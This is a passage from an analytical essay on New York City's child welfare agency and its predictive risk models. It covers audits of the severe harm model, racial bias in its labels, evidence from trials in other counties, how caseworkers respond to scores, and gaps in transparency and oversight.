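ACS defends the model mainly by comparing it with experienced caseworkers. Its officials told the comptroller's auditors that they had made this comparison. In the words of the auditors' 2023 report, which VICE quotes, the model was better at identifying risk, gave fewer false positives and "was more equitable across race/ethnicity".

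The internal audit's finding that the model also beat the agency's older criteria is easy to believe, because a model with hundreds of variables can distinguish between babies whom a blanket rule would treat alike. The claim about caseworkers needs more support. Anyone can reduce false positives by flagging fewer cases, so a fair test would have the caseworkers and the model choose the same number of children from the same files.

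Outsiders have had little chance to check. The auditors found that ACS could not produce logs of its bias testing or say how often it did any. City & State (2023) reported a more favorable finding from the same audit, that ACS showed evidence of taking steps against possible bias. Both findings could be true if ACS ran tests but kept poor records of them. The journalist Todd Feathers had already asked for accuracy and validation studies in a public records request, *Child welfare predictive analytics systems* (Feathers, 2021). After more than eighteen months of extensions, ACS answered that part of the request with one draft document from September 2018 and withheld other records as internal material. In August 2026 the comptroller's follow-up found that the city as a whole still lacked finished procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, Smart Cities Dive reported. It also found that some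 of the city's risk assessments were voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Even with good records, the comparison would depend on how accurate the label is. Anjana Samant, an ACLU attorney, told VICE that ACS's claim assumes caseworkers' substantiations have been largely accurate, even though caseworkers have long had broad leeway to define abuse.

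A small example shows how much this could distort an audit. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 children in each of two groups suffer severe harm, and that in each group the model flags 50 of the harmed children and 90 of the others. But investigators substantiate 80% of the harm in the first group, which the agency watches closely, and only 40% in the second. An auditor working from the records would count 40 correct flags out of 140 in the first group and 20 out of 140 in the second, so the model would appear to be right twice as often about the first group. If the auditor then adjusted the model to make its flags look equally reliable, the agency would flag more of the families it already watches.

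It is harder to say how far the objection applies to this model. Richard Wexler argues in Defector that these models predict whether officials will again mistake poverty for neglect. That is a strong argument against a model that predicts any substantiated report, since 75% of ACS's cases in 2023 alleged neglect alone. It is weaker against the severe harm model, whose current label covers only physical and sexual abuse, because evidence such as a broken bone leaves less room for judgment than an empty refrigerator does in a neglect case.

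A label restricted to physical abuse still leaves some room for racial bias. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, review older hospital research. In one study, doctors treating children with fractures were more likely to look for further injuries, and to report the family, when the child was Black or Hispanic. In another, doctors more often missed abusive head injuries in white children. The studies are over twenty years old, and critics say they left out facts the doctors could see. But if the pattern persists, the label will undercount harm to white children, and ACS's finding that the model is "more equitable" will partly reflect which children doctors checked for further injuries.

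### Evidence from Allegheny County

Allegheny County has better evidence on what happens to racial gaps once staff begin to use a score, although its tool serves a different purpose. When call screeners there decide whether to investigate a report of neglect, they see a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. VICE cites a Carnegie Mellon study in which the tool flagged a third of Black children and a fifth of white children. The tool fails the standard of parity, but the figures alone don't show whether screeners would have done better or worse without it.

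Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to answer that question in their September 2022 paper, using more than 60,000 reports from 2015 to 2020. The county introduced the tool in August 2016. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because the racial gaps in what happened after an investigation had already dropped sharply in the months before. The researchers therefore used reports of abuse as a control group, since Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate all of those whatever the score. If $G$ is the rate of some outcome for Black children minus the rate for white children, their estimate is

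$$(G^{\text{after}}_{\text{neglect}} - G^{\text{before}}_{\text{neglect}}) - (G^{\text{after}}_{\text{abuse}} - G^{\text{before}}_{\text{abuse}}).$$

This triple difference compares the before-to-after change in the Black-white gap for neglect reports with the same change for abuse reports. Anything that shifts the gap equally for both kinds of report cancels out.

Among reports the county investigated, the racial gap in how often it opened a case fell by 5.5 percentage points, or 87%. The gap in removals within three months fell by 2.9 points, or 76%. The tool had no significant effect on the overall racial gap in investigations. But at the highest scores, 19 and 20, the county had been 9.8 points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child, and nearly all of that difference disappeared.

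These effects are large, but there are reasons to be careful with them. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county, as they disclose. The results on cases and removals cover only families whom screeners chose to investigate, and the tool may have changed which families those were. The result for the highest scores lacks the control group, because the county investigates every report of abuse, leaving no gap to compare. That result also seems to be largely due to screeners investigating more *white* families, under a rule that makes investigation the default above a score of 17. This may be welcome to someone who wants equal treatment, but not to someone who thinks the county investigates too many families.

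Still, the study is evidence that a model built on skewed records need not widen racial gaps. Washington, a critic of these tools, cites 2024 research by Martin Eiermann that also suggests they have not increased disparities for Black children.

New York can't rely on the result, because ACS has no screening decision for a score to influence. But ACS can review only a limited number of families, and those ranked just above the cut-off for review have almost the same predicted risk as those just below it. ACS could compare what happened to the two sets of families, separately for each racial group.

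## Who acts on a score and who answers for it

In 2017 Shroff advised agencies to use predictions as an aid to judgment and to study how their staff respond to them. Researchers have since observed caseworkers using a risk score, though in Colorado, not New York.

### Caseworkers with a score on the screen

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county was running a randomized trial in which some teams could see a risk score and others could not. The county filmed 52 meetings and got 41 usable recordings, which covered 207 reports. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will go into out-of-home care within two years. At the time, the chance of placement was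 below 5% for children who scored under 9 and 35% for those who scored 20.

A team read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before opening the score. This is close to what Shroff recommended, since the caseworkers make their own judgment first and then use the score to check it.

In practice the check rarely changed anything. Caseworkers had to decide whether to investigate, and they got little help from mid-range scores. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted placement rate at each score, so a team could have decided what chance of placement justified an investigation and compared every score with that. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team do this.

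When a very high or very low score matched the team's view, nobody questioned it. When it didn't, the team usually faulted the tool for giving too much weight to old reports or to alcohol, or for lacking context. One team declined to investigate a report about a boy with a score of 19. A caseworker reasoned that the boy did not seem malnourished, had soap and had eventually made it home from school.

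Some of these explanations were right. The score used no information from the new report, so a fresh injury could not raise it, and a caseworker who overrode a low score for that reason had better evidence than the score was based on. Caseworkers were mistaken, though, when they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, because the tool did not use criminal records. The bigger problem is that they looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with, so they would not have examined a bad score that matched the team's view.

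The researchers found only two decisions that a high score changed, both toward more scrutiny of the family. Two out of 207 would understate how often scores changed decisions, because only some of the teams could see a score. The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions to investigate (logistic regression coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04), but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, so a score ten points higher could go with anything from 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. Comparing teams that had the score with teams that did not is a better test. Eiermann and colleagues report that in the full trial, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

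*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found clearer effects in another trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors received a score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or got services, with little change for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. One would expect some fall in referrals if more children were living away from the parents whom people might have reported.

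The Northampton supervisors received the score with the case records, while the Colorado teams saw it after they had mostly decided. That may explain much of the difference, although the supervisors also made their decisions at a later stage of a case. If timing matters this much, Shroff was right that an agency has to study how its own staff use a score, because results from another agency may not apply.

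### A flagged case in New York

ACS does not show its caseworkers the severe harm score at all. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, neither the investigators nor the quality assurance reviewers see it. A flagged case goes through these steps:

1. After the model scores the investigation on day 10, the quality assurance unit takes it if it ranks high enough. The Markup puts the number of reviews at 200 or 300 a month.
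2. The reviewers look for gaps in the documentation and casework that the agency requires.
3. If they find any, they speak to the field office and follow up to make sure that it has closed them.
4. A senior specialist may also hold an "action meeting" and direct the investigators to interview relatives or other people who know the family, refer the family to services, or consult clinical experts or the agency's family court lawyers.

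The first three steps come mostly from the city's list, which makes the review sound like a check on paperwork. The fourth comes from The Markup's reporting and ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman. It is the step a family would notice, perhaps through another home visit or a call to a child's teacher.

Hiding the score from caseworkers keeps it from influencing how they interpret an ambiguous bruise. But the reviewers presumably know how ACS chooses their cases, so they know that every file they open is among the riskiest 6%. A caseworker who gets a call from the unit may also guess that the model flagged the family, even without seeing the score.

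The agency went further with a model it introduced in May 2023 to find low-risk investigations that it could close before the usual 60 days. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's list for 2023, deputy directors saw the model's recommendations on days 10 and 40. On day 40 they discussed the case with the caseworker, who then decided whether to close it. ACS did not tell caseworkers that the recommendation came from a model, so as "to not bias the decision-making process". But this may have introduced another bias, because a caseworker who would have disregarded a computer's recommendation, as many did in Colorado, might find it harder to disregard a boss's. The model does not appear in the office's list for 2024, which gives no reason.

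### Measuring what a review does

ACS does not know whether the reviews protect children. Kaufman told The Markup that the agency has not studied how the extra review affects case outcomes, including whether a child ends up in foster care. She said it was not feasible to design an experiment to test this.

That answer reflects a reasonable worry about telling reviewers to skip the child at the top of the list, but ACS could use a lottery only for lower-ranked investigations. It might review the 2,500 highest-ranked investigations each year, as it does now, and fill the last 500 places by lottery from the next 1,000. The number of reviews would stay at 3,000, and the families not drawn would be at nearly the same risk as those drawn.

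Whether the lottery would give a useful answer depends on how much a review helps. Suppose that reviews lower the rate of severe harm from $p_1$ to $p_2$. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, ACS would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

families in each group. If reviews cut the rate from 20% to 15%, to take invented figures, $n$ is about 900. ACS would have enough families in under two years, and would then wait two more to see what happened to the children. If the rate only fell from 20% to 19%, $n$ would be almost 25,000, and the lottery would have to run for about fifty years. So "not feasible" could be true if the benefit is small, but a small benefit would also make the reviews harder to justify.

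Measuring the outcome is harder. A review that prompts more interviews may uncover abuse that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so recorded harm could rise even as children became safer. Hospital records of injuries would help, since investigators do not write them. Some effects would show up much sooner, and ACS could measure them by counting the extra interviews, service referrals and removals in the two groups.

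Other researchers have tested risk scores in child welfare. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized whether the teams assigning investigations could consult a risk score for each of 4,681 reported families. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a natural experiment in a large US county, where a technical constraint let screeners see scores in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. A trial in New York would be more uncomfortable, because it would leave some families without a review rather than some staff without a score. But ACS already leaves about 47,000 investigations a year unreviewed.

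### The ethics board and the approval committee

In his paper, Shroff looked to an external ethics advisory board to help ACS weigh its choices. Abdurahman objects that the board came late and could not bind the agency. Weiner and Chor's timeline supports her first point, since ACS set up its ethical oversight bodies only after its modelers had chosen outcomes and predictors for the first models.

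ACS later had an advisory group, five draft guidelines, and a committee to approve models. A family could hardly appeal to the guidelines, since they were only drafts. The committee has a stated power to reject a model, which addresses part of Abdurahman's objection because the agency can't ignore a veto as it could ignore advice. But many of the technical choices Shroff worried about, such as what to predict or whether to use a family's district, come up long before there is a finished model to reject. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the committee has ever rejected a model, because the city's yearly lists cover only tools that agencies have used.

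### What outsiders can find out

ACS disclosed the severe harm model because New York City requires its agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year. The latest entry gives the model's purpose, the years of the training data and the number of records. But it describes the inputs in only two sentences, as the agency's own administrative data on past and current involvement with child welfare. It does not mention that the variables in the internal audit include the mother's age and a caretaker's mental health, and it gives no error rates.

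The Markup obtained that audit through a public records request. Others, like Todd Feathers, had less success. ACS took nine months to answer another request, releasing three heavily redacted documents about its contracts with New York University and the City University of New York, whose researchers had worked on Shroff's project. It withheld the algorithm under a state exemption for records whose disclosure "could endanger the life or safety of any person". That would be a good reason to withhold a list of scored children, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a model's inputs, many of which appear in the audit that ACS gave The Markup.

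In a 2023 audit, the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, examined the rules that ACS, the police and the education and buildings departments worked under from January 2019 to November 2022. According to the audit, as quoted by VICE, agencies had to report some of their AI tools, but there were "no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI", so ACS was largely free to set its own standards. City & State reported that Mayor Eric Adams had also discontinued the post of algorithms management and policy officer.

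DiNapoli's office followed up in August 2026 and found that the city had partially carried out all three of the office's recommendations but had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city still had no complete inventory of its tools and no formal process for handling the public's concerns about them, City & State reported. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so outsiders cannot independently check whether the ACS entries are complete.

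### Do staff make every decision?

ACS's main answer to its critics is that its staff make the decisions. Kaufman told The Markup that a machine never directly decides on an intervention, and that only a small fraction of cases end with removal. According to Defector, the agency sees no need for public oversight of its algorithms because they only prioritize cases for employees to review.

This seems right as a description of removals, but it fits the choice of cases for review less well. The city grades its tools by autonomy, and the severe harm model is in the lowest grade, "informative", which means that an employee "uses or disregards the tool's outputs at will". However, the agency says that the unit reviews the investigations with the highest scores and that its staff never see those scores, so it is unclear what they could disregard. The ranking practically determines which 3,000 investigations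 get a second look, the one decision the model is supposed to inform.

The critics reply that families have no way to challenge the model. The Markup found in 2025 that ACS tells neither families nor their lawyers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents against ACS in family court, said that nothing in the evidence her office receives suggests the use of such a tool. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the lack of due process and says that the algorithm operates in "complete secrecy". The charge of complete secrecy goes too far, since the model has been on the city's public lists of tools from the start, but parents cannot learn from those lists whether it has flagged their case.

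If parents knew about the score, they could at least correct the record. The model counts past calls about a child, and a parent may know that one of those calls was malicious or concerned a different household. Telling parents while a case is open carries some risk, because a judge who learned that a family ranked in the top 6% might give that too much weight. ACS could avoid most of this risk by telling families after the case closes. The New York Civil Liberties Union supports a state bill, the Digital Fairness Act, that would go further by requiring agencies to inform people when using an automated tool on them and to let them contest the decision.

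The two sides also disagree about what a flag leads to. Shruti Pandey, who directs predictive analytics at ACS, describes the tools as a way to "flag high-risk cases for support". Kiara Harris, a mother who came to the agency's attention because of domestic violence, told Defector that she agreed to preventive services for fear of losing her daughter. She had hoped for help with diapers and other necessities, but got frequent unannounced visits to her home and her daughter's school. Nothing in her account indicates that a model flagged her, but after an experience like hers, a parent might want to know whether one had.

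### Six tools in 2026

The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's newest list, published in March 2026, includes six ACS tools, up from four the year before. In August 2026 Defector called them a "six algorithm suite of surveillance". The count is correct, but one of the six forecasts workloads and does not score families.

| Tool and year of first use | What it predicts | What ACS does with the result |
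|---|---|---|
| Severe harm model, 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within two years | Selects cases for quality assurance review |
| Prevention Score Card, 2021 | A substantiated report within two years of starting preventive services | Groups service providers by their families' risk, so that it can compare them fairly |
| Housing Prioritization, 2023 | An application for a homeless shelter within a year | Helps decide whom to consider for 100 housing vouchers |
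| Caseloads Projection, 2024 | The number of open investigations in each borough | Assigns new staff |
| Service Utilization Model, 2025 | A substantiated report within two years of leaving preventive services | Finds low-risk families who are still in services |
| Family Team Conference Model, 2025 | A substantiated report within two years, scored about 100 days into services | Decides which families' planning meetings its own specialists should attend |

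The last of these has a more direct effect on families than the severe harm model was meant to have. Senior staff use the ranking to decide which families' planning meetings an ACS specialist will join, and the specialist may suggest changes to a family's services. The city's entry lists "family voice" among the tool's purposes but does not mention telling the family about the score.

Since its 2025 update, the severe harm model has also scored families in CARES, a program ACS uses instead of a standard investigation for a growing share of its child protection cases. So a family can get a severe harm score even though the agency has decided not to investigate it.

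Federal policy favors more of these tools. In May 2026 the federal government offered $6 million for pilot projects, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026). StateScoop reported that eight states, the Muscogee Creek Nation and the District of Columbia received roughly $600,000 each. New York was not among them. The agency's official notice, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, refers to finding families who may benefit from "earlier or more targeted support", much as Pandey does.

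On 25 November 2025 the New York City Council voted 48–0 for a law creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to supervise the tools city agencies use, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The office is to assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action. A companion bill requires it to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed, according to the New York City Council (2025).

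The city was supposed to set up the office by June 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that the budget included $1.4 million for six employees but there was no sign the office existed. City Hall said that month that the work was moving ahead, but it had announced nothing more by late August. An assessment before deployment would come eight years too late for the severe harm model, so the office would have to review it under its broader power to analyze tools that agencies already use.
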